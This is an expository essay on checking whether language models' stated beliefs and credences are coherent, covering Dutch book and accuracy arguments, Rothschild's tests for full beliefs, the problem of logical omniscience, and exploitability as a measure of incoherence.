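# Testing Language Models' Stated Beliefs for Coherence Without Demanding Logical Omniscience

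## Beliefs, bets, accuracy and the demand to know all of logic

A coherence test checks whether an agent's opinions fit together, not whether each one is true. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who believes that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and also that she wrote fewer than four. A listener can tell that this person has made a mistake without knowing how many novels Eliot wrote. Philosophers and statisticians have two standard ways to make this idea exact, one based on bets and the other on a score for accuracy. Computer scientists have recently begun running such tests on large language models because these models make many statements that nobody can yet check.

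An agent can pass the usual form of either test only by knowing all of logic and a good deal of mathematics. Philosophers have argued over this requirement since the 1960s. A language model that contradicts itself about tomorrow's weather fails, and so does one that merely hasn't worked out a hard theorem. An auditor would like to tell these two failures apart.

### Credences, worlds and a sure loss

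A full belief is an all-or-nothing attitude in which an agent, whether a person or a program, takes a claim to be true. "I think I switched off the gas" reports a full belief. A credence is a degree of confidence from 0 to 1, so "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas" reports a credence of 0.7. In this literature, a world assigns true or false to every claim under discussion. If the only claims are "it will rain tomorrow" and its denial, classical logic allows only two worlds, one with rain and one without.

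The betting test treats a credence as a fair price. An agent with credence 0.6 in a claim should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.6, a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain and credence 0.6 that it will not. It buys a bet on each for a total of 1.2. Exactly one of the bets returns 1, so the agent loses 0.2 whether or not it rains. A set of bets is a Dutch book if the agent's credences make each bet acceptable but the bets together lose money in every world counted.

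The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses several good objections. The agent can refuse to bet, in which case it is unclear why a possible loss should matter. A generous bookmaker could reverse every bet and give the agent a sure gain. And bets that are acceptable one at a time may not be acceptable together. For example, a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two two-dollar bets but sensibly refuse to take both. The usual defence, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, treats the lost money as a symptom of the real fault, which is that the agent's evaluations conflict.

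### Accuracy without money

The other test scores the credences directly instead of using bets. The best-known score, the Brier penalty, squares the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adds up the squares. If it rains, the agent with credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52. If it stays dry, the sum is the same. An agent with 0.5 in each would score 0.50 either way. The second pair of credences is therefore closer to the truth whether or not it rains, which is called accuracy dominance.

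The philosopher James Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), presents this as a reason to be coherent that appeals only to accuracy, which every believer already has cause to care about. The argument depends on the choice of penalty. If we add up the plain gaps without squaring them, the pair 0.6 and 0.6 gets a penalty of exactly 1 in both worlds. No other pair gets a lower penalty in both, because any pair's penalties in the two worlds add up to 2. Defenders of the accuracy test therefore insist on strictly proper penalties, under which a person with any given credence expects that credence to score best. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, show the difference with a person whose real credence is 0.6. Under the Brier penalty, that person expects a score of 0.24 from announcing 0.6 and a slightly worse 0.2425 from announcing 0.65.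 With plain gaps, the expected penalty falls from 0.48 to 0.47, so the person does better by exaggerating. That seems a decent reason to distrust plain gaps, though someone who cares only about closeness to the truth might want a further argument.

### Two theorems and a missing ingredient

Two theorems say exactly which credences pass. Let W be a set of worlds, and for each world w in W let v_w(X) be 1 if claim X is true at w and 0 if it is false. Let c(X) be the agent's credence in X, for each claim on some finite list. Say that c is a weighted average over W if there are worlds w₁, …, w_k in W and weights λ₁, …, λ_k, none of them negative and all summing to 1, such that for every claim X on the list

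c(X) = λ₁·v_w₁(X) + … + λ_k·v_w_k(X).

- **De Finetti's theorem:** there is no Dutch book against c over W if and only if c is a weighted average over W.
- **The theorem of Predd and colleagues:** for any continuous, strictly proper penalty summed over the claims, no rival dominates c in accuracy over W if and only if c is a weighted average over W.

The reason the two conditions coincide is easiest to see with the Brier penalty. Treat the credences as a point in space, with one coordinate per claim. Each world is also a point, a corner of the unit cube, and the weighted averages fill in the solid shape that has those corners. Suppose c lies outside the shape, and let g be the nearest point inside it. Because the shape has no dents, the angle at g between the line to c and the line to any world v is at least a right angle, and so

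|v − c|² ≥ |v − g|² + |g − c|².

The squared distance from v is the Brier penalty at v, so g has a lower penalty than c in every world, by at least |g − c|². The same differences between c and g also give the losing bets. If the agent buys c(X) − g(X) units of the bet on each claim X at its own price, selling where this number is negative, it loses at least |g − c|² in every world. In the rain case, g is the pair 0.5 and 0.5. The agent buys 0.1 units of each bet and loses 0.02, which is the difference between the Brier penalties of 0.52 for c and 0.50 for g.

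Conversely, suppose c is a weighted average. With the same weights, the agent's average winnings over the worlds are zero for any set of bets at its prices, so the bets cannot lose in every world. A rival's average penalty, weighted the same way, is higher than c's, so the rival must do worse than c in at least one world. Predd and colleagues prove the general case by replacing squared distance with a broader family of distance measures, one for each proper penalty.

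W is an input to both theorems. Nothing in either proof settles which worlds belong in it. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, makes a point of stating both results with W left blank, and it is worth seeing how much hangs on the blank. Suppose the claim that it will not rain reaches the agent as a long formula, and the agent has not noticed that the formula denies the claim about rain. Add to W a world in which both claims are true:

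| World | Agent's result from the two bets | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.6 | Penalty for 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rain claim is true | −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Only the formula is true | −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Both are true | +0.8 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The agent no longer faces a sure loss, and its credences are no longer dominated. They are still 0.6 and 0.6, but they are now a weighted average of the three rows, with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Adding worlds can only make the test easier to pass, so removing them can only make it harder. If W contains only the actual world, an agent must be certain of every truth on the list, and certain that everything else on it is false, to pass.

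### What follows from counting only logically possible worlds

The usual choice for W is the set of logically possible worlds, those that break no law of classical logic. The weighted averages are then exactly the credences that obey the ordinary laws of probability. But an agent with such credences must be logically omniscient, meaning that it is certain of every logical truth and believes every logical consequence of what it believes. A logical truth has the value 1 in every such world, and any weighted average of 1s is 1, so the agent must be certain of it. If A entails B, then B is true in every world where A is, so the agent must be at least as confident of B as of A. An agent certain of several premises must also be certain of whatever they jointly entail, however long the proof.

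Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, raised the difficulty against his own theory. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Most people would instead give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1. But the definition of π and the axioms of arithmetic determine the digit, so only one assignment of truth values is consistent with them. If each bet pays 1 when it wins, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can sell the agent bets on the nine wrong digits at 0.1 each, buy a bet on the right one at 0.1, and gain 1.8 in every world counted as possible. The Brier penalty for the ten credences is 0.9, against 0 for a person who knows the digit.

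Hacking (1988), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, argues that the problem is entirely general. For π there is a known method, though it is laborious. For other questions, either nobody knows a method or somebody does but the person making the decision has no access to it. The problem is worse in logic generally, because no mechanical procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth.

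Cost is not the whole of the difficulty, though, as a much smaller example from Pettigrew shows. A first-year student has just learned the method of truth tables and has to determine the status of Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The arrow means "if … then", and an arrow statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. The whole calculation takes four rows:

| p | q | p → q | (p → q) → p | ((p → q) → p) → p |
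|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | T | T |
| F | T | T | F | T |
| F | F | T | F | T |

The formula is true in every row of the truth table, so it is a logical truth. Before drawing the table, the student might have credence 0.7 in the formula. Someone could then buy from the student, for 0.7, a bet that pays 1 if the formula is true, and collect 1 in every logically possible world. Few teachers would call the student irrational for being unsure at first, or for growing more confident as each T goes into the last column.

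Ramsey's defence of the betting test does not help much here. In the rain case, one can say that the agent's evaluations conflict. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they haven't heard of the proof, need not have evaluated the same thing in two ways. The same is true of the student. Some philosophers accept the verdict anyway and treat omniscience as a standard for ideal reasoners. Pettigrew, following Hacking, would change W to include every world the agent has not yet ruled out.

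### Getting a stated belief out of a language model

All of this applies to a language model only after someone has elicited opinions from it. A stated belief is what the model asserts, or the confidence it reports or shows, when someone asks it about a claim. The term leaves open whether a belief lies behind the answer. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) likewise describes coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match its beliefs in any meaningful sense.

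The simplest procedure is to ask the model whether a claim is true and treat its answer as a full belief. To get something like a credence, one can ask for a number. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, prompt the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct.

Researchers can also measure a model's credence from how it produces text instead of from what it reports. A model generates its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. After a yes-or-no question, the probability of the token "yes" can serve as a credence. In a variant called P(True), which *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes, the model first answers a question and then judges its own answer, and the probability of the token "True" is the score. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived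 Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares the numerical methods with two others, one based on how often the same answer comes up across repeated runs and one based on the hedging words that the model chooses.

These readings are not interchangeable, and even a single method can give very different numbers for the same answer. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text that preceded them. The answers' tokens had an average probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. An auditor who reports "the model's credence" without saying how it was elicited therefore leaves out important information.

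### Testing without an answer key

A model's statements often can't be checked against the truth, because the event lies in the future or because the model knows more about the question than any available judge. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts 50% on Argentina winning the 2026 football World Cup. Whether or not that forecast is good, the model should put at least 50% on Argentina surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, although the check cannot show which. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give a political version of the rain case, in which a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. A trader could bet against both parties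 at those odds and profit whoever won.

Such a test can find some errors early, using only the answers and the logical relations among them, but passing it does not prove good judgment. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

The auditor has to work out those relations. This is easy in Andrews and Sarkar's basic experiment, which asks about the next day's return on a share, sorted into four ranges, and about combinations of those ranges. There are only four possible worlds, one for each range. But if an auditor adds a question about a remote digit of π and still wants to count only logically possible worlds, they have to compute the digit to know which worlds those are. The test was supposed to work without an answer key, but it needs one for hard logic and mathematics.

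## How bets and accuracy test a set of full beliefs

The tests described so far apply to credences, but a language model's yes-or-no answers come without numbers, as do most of the opinions people state. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild worked out how to run both tests on full beliefs by attaching a bet and a score to each belief. *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings* (Rooyakkers, 2025) restates Rothschild's results and extends them to plans for revising beliefs.

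Rothschild's tests are more lenient than requiring that all the beliefs can be true together, as an example shows. A host has invited Ana and Ben to dinner. She believes that Ana will come (P) and that Ben will come (Q). She has also heard that they have quarrelled, so she believes that they will not both come. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all three.

### Betting on a belief

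Rothschild starts from the Lockean thesis, which says that an agent fully believes a claim if and only if her credence in it is at or above some threshold t. So if the host believes that Ana will come, her credence in P is at least t. A bet that returns 1 if Ana comes is then worth at least t to her, so she should be willing to buy it for t. The same goes for her other beliefs, and for any number of bets on each. If a bettor can choose a quantity of each bet to sell her so that she loses money overall in every world, there is a one-way Dutch book against her, called "one-way" because she only buys bets.

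Suppose the bettor sells the host one bet on each of her three beliefs:

| World | True beliefs | Host's result at t = 0.6 | Host's result at t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both come | 2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Only Ana comes | 2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Only Ben comes | 2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Neither comes | 1 | −0.8 | −1.1 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the bets cost 1.8 in total, and the host makes a profit of 0.2 unless both guests stay away. At 0.7, they cost 2.1. At most two of her beliefs can be true, so the bets pay at most 2 and she loses at least 0.1 whoever turns up.

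### Scoring a belief

The accuracy test adds a reward r to the agent's score for each true belief and subtracts a penalty s for each false one. Claims she does not believe score nothing. Easwaran develops this method in *Dr. Truthlove* (2015), and it also appears in his joint work with Branden Fitelson. Dorst uses it in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* to defend the Lockean thesis. Both draw on William James's view that seeking truth and avoiding error are separate aims, which people may balance differently.

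The threshold t for belief depends on the balance between r, the reward for believing a truth, and s, the penalty for believing a falsehood. An agent with credence c in a claim expects to score c·r − (1 − c)·s by believing it. This is at least zero exactly when c ≥ s/(r + s), so t = s/(r + s). The threshold is 0.6 for someone who gives error one and a half times as much weight as truth, and 5/6 for someone who gives it five times as much.

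Some claims may matter more than others, so Rothschild gives each claim a weight x that multiplies both the reward and the penalty, leaving t unchanged. In units where r + s = 1, a true belief of weight x scores (1 − t)x and a false one scores −tx. These are the profit and loss on x bets bought at price t. A one-way book is therefore also a weighting on which the agent scores below zero in every world and would do better to believe nothing.

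### The one-way theorem and its proof

Let W be a finite set of worlds and B a set of full beliefs. Rothschild proves that the following conditions are equivalent:

- There is no one-way Dutch book against B at price t.
- There is no weighting on which B scores below zero in every world.
- Some credence function that is a weighted average over W gives every belief in B a credence of at least t.

The agent need not have the credences in the last condition, or any credences at all. Easwaran takes full belief as basic and treats the credence function as a way to summarise a pattern of beliefs, whereas Dorst wants to reduce belief to credence. The theorem holds either way, which is useful when only yes-or-no answers are available.

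For the proof, write down a grid with one row for each world and one column for each belief. The entry is 1 − t where the belief is true and −t where it is false. The host's grid looks like this:

| World | P | Q | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both come | 1 − t | 1 − t | −t |
| Only Ana comes | 1 − t | −t | 1 − t |
| Only Ben comes | −t | 1 − t | 1 − t |
| Neither comes | −t | −t | 1 − t |

The bettor picks a quantity, zero or more, for each column. The host's result in a world is the sum of the entries in that world's row, each multiplied by its column's quantity. A book is a choice of quantities that makes the host's result negative in every world.

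The same grid also yields credences if we assign the rows nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Multiplying each entry in a column by its row's weight and adding the results gives the credence in that column's belief, minus t. The credence function required by the theorem is a choice of weights that makes every column's total zero or more.

A book and such a credence function can't both exist. If they did, we could average the host's results from the book over the worlds, using the row weights. Since she loses in every world, the average is negative. But the average also equals the sum of each column total times that column's quantity. None of the totals or quantities is negative, so the average can't be negative.

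One of them must exist by Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. Treat the host's results in the different worlds as the coordinates of a point. As the bettor varies the quantities, these points form a cone with its tip at zero. If there is no book, the cone never enters the region where every coordinate is negative. The cone and this region are both convex (they have no dents), so a flat surface through zero can separate them, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the row weights. None of the weights can be negative, because the all-negative region extends without limit in every coordinate and a negative weight would put part of it on the wrong side of the surface.

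### The highest threshold at which the host passes

How high can t go before the host fails? By the theorem, we can answer by looking for the credences that treat her worst-supported belief as well as possible. Let a be the weight on both guests coming, b on only Ana, d on only Ben and e on neither. The task is a small linear programme:

maximise t, subject to

a + b ≥ t (Ana will come),
a + d ≥ t (Ben will come),
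b + d + e ≥ t (they will not both come),
a + b + d + e = 1, with no weight negative.

Adding the first three lines gives 2a + 2b + 2d + e ≥ 3t. The left side equals 2 − e, which is at most 2, so t is at most 2/3. Setting a, b and d to 1/3 and e to 0 reaches that limit. The table of results covered only equal quantities. These credences put all three beliefs above a threshold of 0.6, so no other quantities produce a book at that threshold either.

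The bettor's matching problem is to divide one unit of stake among the three bets to minimize the largest possible payout. Dividing it equally keeps the payout to 2/3 or less, so the bettor is guaranteed a profit at any price above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the host avoids a guaranteed loss. With one bet on each belief, the host breaks even if anyone comes and loses 1 if nobody does. In terms of accuracy, a price of 2/3 corresponds to a score that subtracts twice as much for a false belief as it adds for a true one. Easwaran finds the same limit for a similar set of beliefs over three worlds.

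A shortcut helps with larger sets. If at most k of an agent's n beliefs are true in any one world, placing one bet on each belief costs nt in total and returns at most k, so the agent can pass only if t ≤ k/n.

### Lotteries and prefaces

The host can pass even though one of her beliefs has to be false. Two well-known cases suggest that this tolerance is a merit. In the first, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Someone believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that some ticket will win. These beliefs are inconsistent, but each has excellent support. If the believer's credence that any given ticket will win is 0.001, their credence that it will lose is 0.999, so they pass at any threshold up to 0.999.

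In the other case, a careful author believes every claim in her book. She also knows that every earlier book on the subject contained mistakes, so she writes in the preface that this one surely does too. A book with n claims gives her n + 1 beliefs, of which at most n can be true, so the highest passable threshold is n/(n + 1). Easwaran notes that 100 claims are enough for her to have a credence above 0.99 in each claim and in the preface. The limit is then 100/101, or about 0.9901, but she reaches it only in the odd case where two errors never occur together. If the errors are independent and she has a credence of 0.99 in each claim, her credence in the preface reaches 0.99 once the book has 459 claims. The host's beliefs have the same structure as a two-claim book with a preface, so her limit is 2/3.

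To be consistent, the author would have to delete an honest preface or give up some well-researched claim. A language model that answers a thousand questions and adds that some of the answers are probably wrong is in the same position, and it would be perverse to mark it down for the warning.

Many philosophers reject the lottery verdict and hold that you should believe only that your ticket is very likely to lose. Dorst, who used to agree with them, replies that ordinary speech supports the verdict. It sounds wrong to say "it will probably rain, but I don't think it will", and people readily say they think a ticket will lose. Dorst grants that there may be a stricter attitude that involves ruling out the alternatives, but denies that it is belief.

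On the threshold view, however, an agent can believe two claims without believing their conjunction, so her beliefs need not be closed under logical consequence. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) calls this a substantial drawback and develops a rival rule from Hannes Leitgeb, under which an agent's strongest belief has to remain probable when she learns something compatible with it. In the lottery, suppose you learn that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 has won. Your credence that ticket 1 lost drops to a half, so under Leitgeb's rule you should not have believed it in the first place. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) keeps the threshold and works out when the resulting beliefs are closed. Dorst objects to always requiring closure because considerations of accuracy do not support it. For judging a long list of separate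 assertions, that seems right to me only in a limited sense, because the lenient rule avoids punishing a sensible preface but also gives up a check that many people expect of careful reasoning.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Two beliefs that contradict each other fail the test whenever t is above 0.5, because the two bets together cost more than 1 and at most one of them pays. But checking only for contradictory pairs is not enough, because a set without any can fail even at low thresholds. Rothschild gives a general construction, which we can illustrate with job applications. Suppose ten candidates apply for two posts, and someone believes of each candidate that he or she will get one. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but only two of the ten will be true, so the set passes only at thresholds up to 0.2. With four candidates the limit would be 0.5, and by adding candidates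 we can make it as low as we like.

### When the agent must also sell

The one-way test leaves out the claims an agent does not believe. On the Lockean view, her credence in each of those claims is below t, so she should be willing to sell a bet on it for t. In a two-way Dutch book, she buys bets on claims she believes, sells bets on claims she does not, and loses money overall in every world.

Suppose the host, again at a threshold of 0.6, does not believe that at least one guest will come. The bettor sells her the usual three bets for 1.8 and pays her 0.6 for a bet that at least one guest will come, so she has spent a net 1.2. If one or both guests come, she collects 2 and pays out 1. If neither comes, she collects 1 and pays out nothing. She therefore gets back exactly 1 in every world and loses 0.2.

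Accuracy has a counterpart here too. By not believing a claim, the agent forgoes the reward if it is true and avoids the penalty if it is false. Her result from the two-way bets is therefore the score of her beliefs minus the score of the opposite set, which contains exactly the claims that she leaves out. If she loses in every world, the opposite set dominates hers. Conversely, if any rival set dominates hers, we can give zero weight to the claims on which they agree and read off a two-way book from the rest. Rothschild's second theorem says that these conditions are equivalent:

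- There is no two-way Dutch book against B at price t.
- There is no weighting on which some rival set of beliefs scores higher than B in every world.
- Some weighted average over W gives every claim in B a credence of at least t, and every claim outside B a credence of at most t.

Rothschild calls a set that meets the last condition "almost Lockean complete", with "almost" because a claim with a credence of exactly t may be either in the set or out of it. The proof applies the same lemma to a larger grid, with a column for every claim and the signs reversed in the columns for non-beliefs.

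The host can also pass this test, but she needs more beliefs. Four worlds allow sixteen distinct claims about who comes, including one true in every world and one true in none. With the credences of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, eight of those claims have a credence of at least 2/3 and the other eight have at most 1/3. If she believes exactly the first eight, she is safe at 0.6. Those eight include her original three and the claim that at least one guest will come.

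### Must anyone bet against what they do not believe?

Rothschild finds it natural that people should bet on their full beliefs, but less obvious that they should bet against everything else. The answer depends largely on why they lack the belief. Pettigrew (2015), in *Accuracy and the Credence-Belief Connection*, separates disbelief, where credence is below 1 − t, from suspended judgment, where credence is in the middle range. Suppose the threshold t is 0.9 and someone suspends judgment on whether a fair coin will land heads. Her credence is 0.5, so selling a bet on heads for 0.9 is a good deal for her, and suspending judgment doesn't make the sale unreasonable.

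But she might have no credence to consult, because she has never thought about the claim or knows almost nothing about the subject. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) offers a way to model such a person by interpreting her number for a claim as the most she will pay for a bet on it. If she has little evidence either way, she might pay at most 0.2 for a bet on the claim and at most 0.2 for a bet on its denial. She doesn't have to be willing to sell either bet at that price.

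Easwaran allows for a related distinction by restricting the test to an agenda, a list of claims towards which the agent has some attitude. This makes the two-way test more reasonable, because it leaves out questions nobody has asked, for which there is no response to interpret. When a model has considered a question and declined to assert either answer, there is at least a case for treating its response as a non-belief.

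### Why a book should count on every weighting

Both theorems let the bettor choose the quantities, so they test the agent's beliefs on every possible weighting. A single weighting, even one that reflects the claims' actual importance, can hide a plain contradiction. Suppose someone believes both that it will rain and that it will not, with t = 0.6, and gives the rain claim a weight of 100 and its denial a weight of 1. Dropping the belief in rain makes her do worse if it rains, and dropping only the other belief makes her do worse if it stays dry, so no rival set dominates hers. If both weights are 1, she loses 0.2 whether or not it rains and would do better to hold neither belief.

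Even with equal weights, a set of beliefs can be undominated and still fit no credences, as Easwaran found with some help from Fitelson. Suppose a theft has four suspects, Al, Bea, Cy and Di, exactly one of whom is guilty. A detective with a threshold of 0.55 believes that Bea is innocent, that Cy is innocent, that Di is innocent, and that one of the four did it. She believes nothing else. With equal weights, no rival set dominates hers, but no credences fit it. She does not believe that Al is innocent, so the other three can have at most 0.55 between them. The two least likely of those three then have at most 0.37 between them, which leaves at least 0.63 for Al and the remaining suspect. That is above her threshold, so she should believe that one of that pair did it, but she doesn't.

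Doubling the weight on "Al is innocent" reveals the fault in the detective's beliefs. Suppose a rival shares all of them and has four more: that Al is innocent, that the thief is Al or Bea, that the thief is Al or Cy, and that the thief is Al or Di. Whoever is guilty, these four beliefs together gain 3r − 2s, which is 0.25 when r is 0.45 and s is 0.55. Easwaran conjectured that testing on all weightings would catch every such case, and Rothschild's second theorem confirms it.

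Whereas an agent with incoherent credences is dominated on every continuous, strictly proper penalty, one with incoherent full beliefs may be dominated on only some weightings. Rothschild suggests that this is still a fault because an agent may be uncertain about the right weights, or there may be no definite weights to know, so it is prudent to avoid domination on all of them. Rooyakkers argues that it is bad to do surely worse on even one legitimate way of evaluating beliefs when another set of beliefs would avoid this on all of them. A person who cares only about her own weighting could still dismiss domination on other weightings. That reply is weaker for a language model whose answers go to many people, since they will not all care about the same questions.

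### Silence about a theorem and belief in a contradiction

The two tests differ greatly in how much logic they require of an agent. Suppose W contains only logically possible worlds, and the student has not yet worked out Peirce's Law. If she has no belief about it, she has no bet on it to buy in the one-way test. More generally, giving up a belief can never create a one-way book, because it only removes bets. But if she believes that the law is false, she pays t for a bet that returns nothing in any world. She then fails the test at every threshold above zero, no matter how hard the truth table was to complete.

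A contradiction spread over several beliefs is easier to miss. At a threshold of 0.9, any set of nine or fewer beliefs that cannot all be true will fail, since even with nine, at most eight can be true, and 8/9 is less than 0.9. Ten such beliefs can pass if every nine of them can be true together. The tolerance that lets the author of the preface pass therefore also lets some people pass who have failed to notice a contradiction.

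The two-way test also penalises an agent for not believing a logical truth. If the student does not believe Peirce's Law, she must sell a bet on it for t and is certain to lose 1 − t. To pass, an agent must believe every logical truth on the list, but she need not believe everything that follows from her beliefs taken together. Easwaran's stricter standard also requires her to believe whatever follows from any single belief, because replacing a belief with an unbelieved consequence of it never lowers her score and sometimes raises it.

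The one-way test is clearly the better starting point for an auditor who wants to excuse ignorance, but it still does not excuse an honest mistake. Suppose a model relies on a misprinted table and states a remote digit of π incorrectly. If W contains only worlds that respect arithmetic, the assertion is false in all of them, and the model fails just as it would for contradicting itself. Including more worlds in W could change that verdict, but a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would pass whichever worlds the auditor chose.

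## The view that every logical possibility counts

An auditor who wanted to excuse a model for repeating a misprinted digit of π would have to add to W a world in which the misprint is correct. Many philosophers refuse to add such worlds because they hold that W should contain every logically possible world and nothing else. On their view, full rationality requires certainty about every logical truth, however long its proof is. Dogramaci (2018) opposes this requirement in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, but he reports that it is very popular among Bayesians, who model rational opinion with probabilities, as long as it concerns an ideally rational person.

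### Why logic might differ from other subjects

The philosopher Richard Foley objected that knowing every empirical fact is just as much an ideal as knowing all of logic. Nobody calls a person irrational for not knowing how many novels George Eliot wrote, so it is unclear why ignorance of logic should be treated differently. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies (2015) defends the "asymmetry thesis" that rationality requires omniscience and infallibility about logic but not about empirical matters.

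Suppose a demon feeds a woman false experiences, so she believes in trees and houses that aren't there. Her beliefs are false, but she has responded sensibly to what she sees. Now suppose the demon makes contradictions seem true to her, so she believes them. We would find it much harder to say that she is reasoning well and has just been unlucky. Smithies thinks this is also hard to say if she considers whether contradictions are false and can't decide.

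David Christensen gives a second case. Kelly knows that there is a grizzly cub close by and that anyone near a cub is in danger, but she never connects the two facts. Cherry also knows that cubs mean danger, but she doesn't know where Kelly is. Neither believes that Kelly is in danger, yet only Kelly has made a mistake in her thinking, because Cherry couldn't work out where Kelly is just by thinking better. Christensen argues that removing every mistake of Kelly's kind would result in logical omniscience.

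Smithies attributes the difference to where justification comes from. Experience justifies empirical beliefs, and experience can mislead. But he holds that a logical truth itself justifies believing it, so everyone has conclusive justification for every logical truth, even people who have never seen a proof. He confines the argument to logic but thinks it extends to arithmetic and other subjects that people can settle by reasoning alone.

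The bear case shows that some failures of logic are faults. But Kelly missed one short step, and someone who misses a proof of a thousand lines may not have made the same kind of mistake. Smithies partly concedes this by separating ordinary standards, which allow for human limits, from ideal standards, which do not. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, doubts that even ideal agents must be logically omniscient. An infallible reasoner might get evidence, perhaps from a trusted but mistaken expert, that its beliefs about logic are irrational. Ignoring the expert would seem dogmatic, so omniscience can conflict with following the evidence. On Smithies's account, a thinker with such evidence still has justification for those beliefs but may be unable to use it.

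### Ideals that nobody can meet

Smithies argues that people can be under a requirement they have no hope of satisfying. One example is patients with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse. The belief is irrational even though they can't give it up.

Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* offers a more general answer, based on how the word "ought" works. Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true under the same library rules, but the second takes it as given that she will be late. Similarly, everyday judgments of rationality take some of a thinker's mental limits as given, while judgments of ideal rationality take none.

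In everyday judgments, we excuse poor memory and slow calculation but not prejudice or an inflated opinion of one's own driving, even though these may be just as common. Room for improvement doesn't distinguish the two groups, because people can train their memories too. Carr concludes that any such line depends on convention or context, and that only the ideal standard avoids this. Two auditors who excuse different limits could therefore mark the same answers differently, and an excuse based on what current models can work out would need revising whenever a better model appeared.

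Carr also explains why the ideal does not extend to believing every truth. Suppose p is true and you are unsure of it. A rule to believe all truths would require you to believe p and also to believe that you are unsure of p. But once you are certain of p, the second belief is false. Logical truths don't change when someone comes to believe them, so a rule to believe every logical truth doesn't have this problem.

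This does not make the ideal a good tool for sorting excusable errors from inexcusable ones. Carr holds that an account of ordinary rationality also needs facts about human psychology and the conventions people have adopted.

### Why a user might prefer the strict standard

An auditor has a more practical reason to ignore excuses. Inconsistent answers can do the same harm whether or not the model could have found the inconsistency. Suppose a hospital manager asks a language model about next month's rota, and the model answers that the hospital will follow each of eight staffing rules. The hospital can follow any seven of the rules together but not all eight, and discovering this takes a long computer search. The manager relies on the answers, and one night the ward has no doctor.

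If W includes only logically possible worlds, the one-way test flags these answers at a threshold of 0.9, as it does any clash among nine or fewer beliefs. If the auditor adds a world in which the hospital keeps all eight rules, the model passes. The strict standard therefore gives the more useful warning here. It is also fairly lenient when combined with the one-way test, since a model is not penalized for declining to say whether the hospital can keep all eight rules.

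### How far an agent is from coherence

Calling an agent incoherent is not very informative if every real agent is incoherent by the strict standard, so defenders of that standard measure how incoherent an agent is. One measure is exploitability, the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor can guarantee against an agent's stated credences. The stake is the amount a bet pays if it wins, so a bet with a stake of 0.5 costs 0.35 at a credence of 0.7.

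Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A, and a bettor sells it a bet on each claim with a stake of 0.5 per bet. The model pays 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 and gets back 0.50 whether or not A is true, so the bettor is sure to make 0.10 on a total stake of 1. Moving some of the stake from one bet to the other would lower this guaranteed profit, because the model would collect more in one of the two cases, and this would outweigh any rise in what it paid.

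The agent's exploitability, 0.1, is also the distance from its credences to the nearest coherent ones. Coherent credences in A and not-A must add up to 1, but the agent's credences of 0.7 and 0.5 add up to 1.2. Taking 0.1 off each gives the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4, and any other coherent pair would change at least one credence by more than 0.1. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that exploitability always equals this distance, which is the smallest ε for which some coherent credences g differ from the agent's credences c by at most ε on every claim.

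To see why, let λ(X) be the stake on claim X, positive if the agent buys the bet and negative if it sells, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to 1. Because g is a weighted average of worlds, we can use its weights to average the agent's results. The average is

Σ λ(X)·(g(X) − c(X)),

which is at least −ε. The agent's result in some world must be at least as good as its average, so no bettor can guarantee more than ε.

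The bettor can also get as much as ε. For any δ smaller than ε, the box around c that extends δ in each direction contains no coherent credences. The box and the set of coherent credences are both convex, so a flat surface separates them, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives stakes on which the agent loses at least δ in every world. We can choose δ as close to ε as we like.

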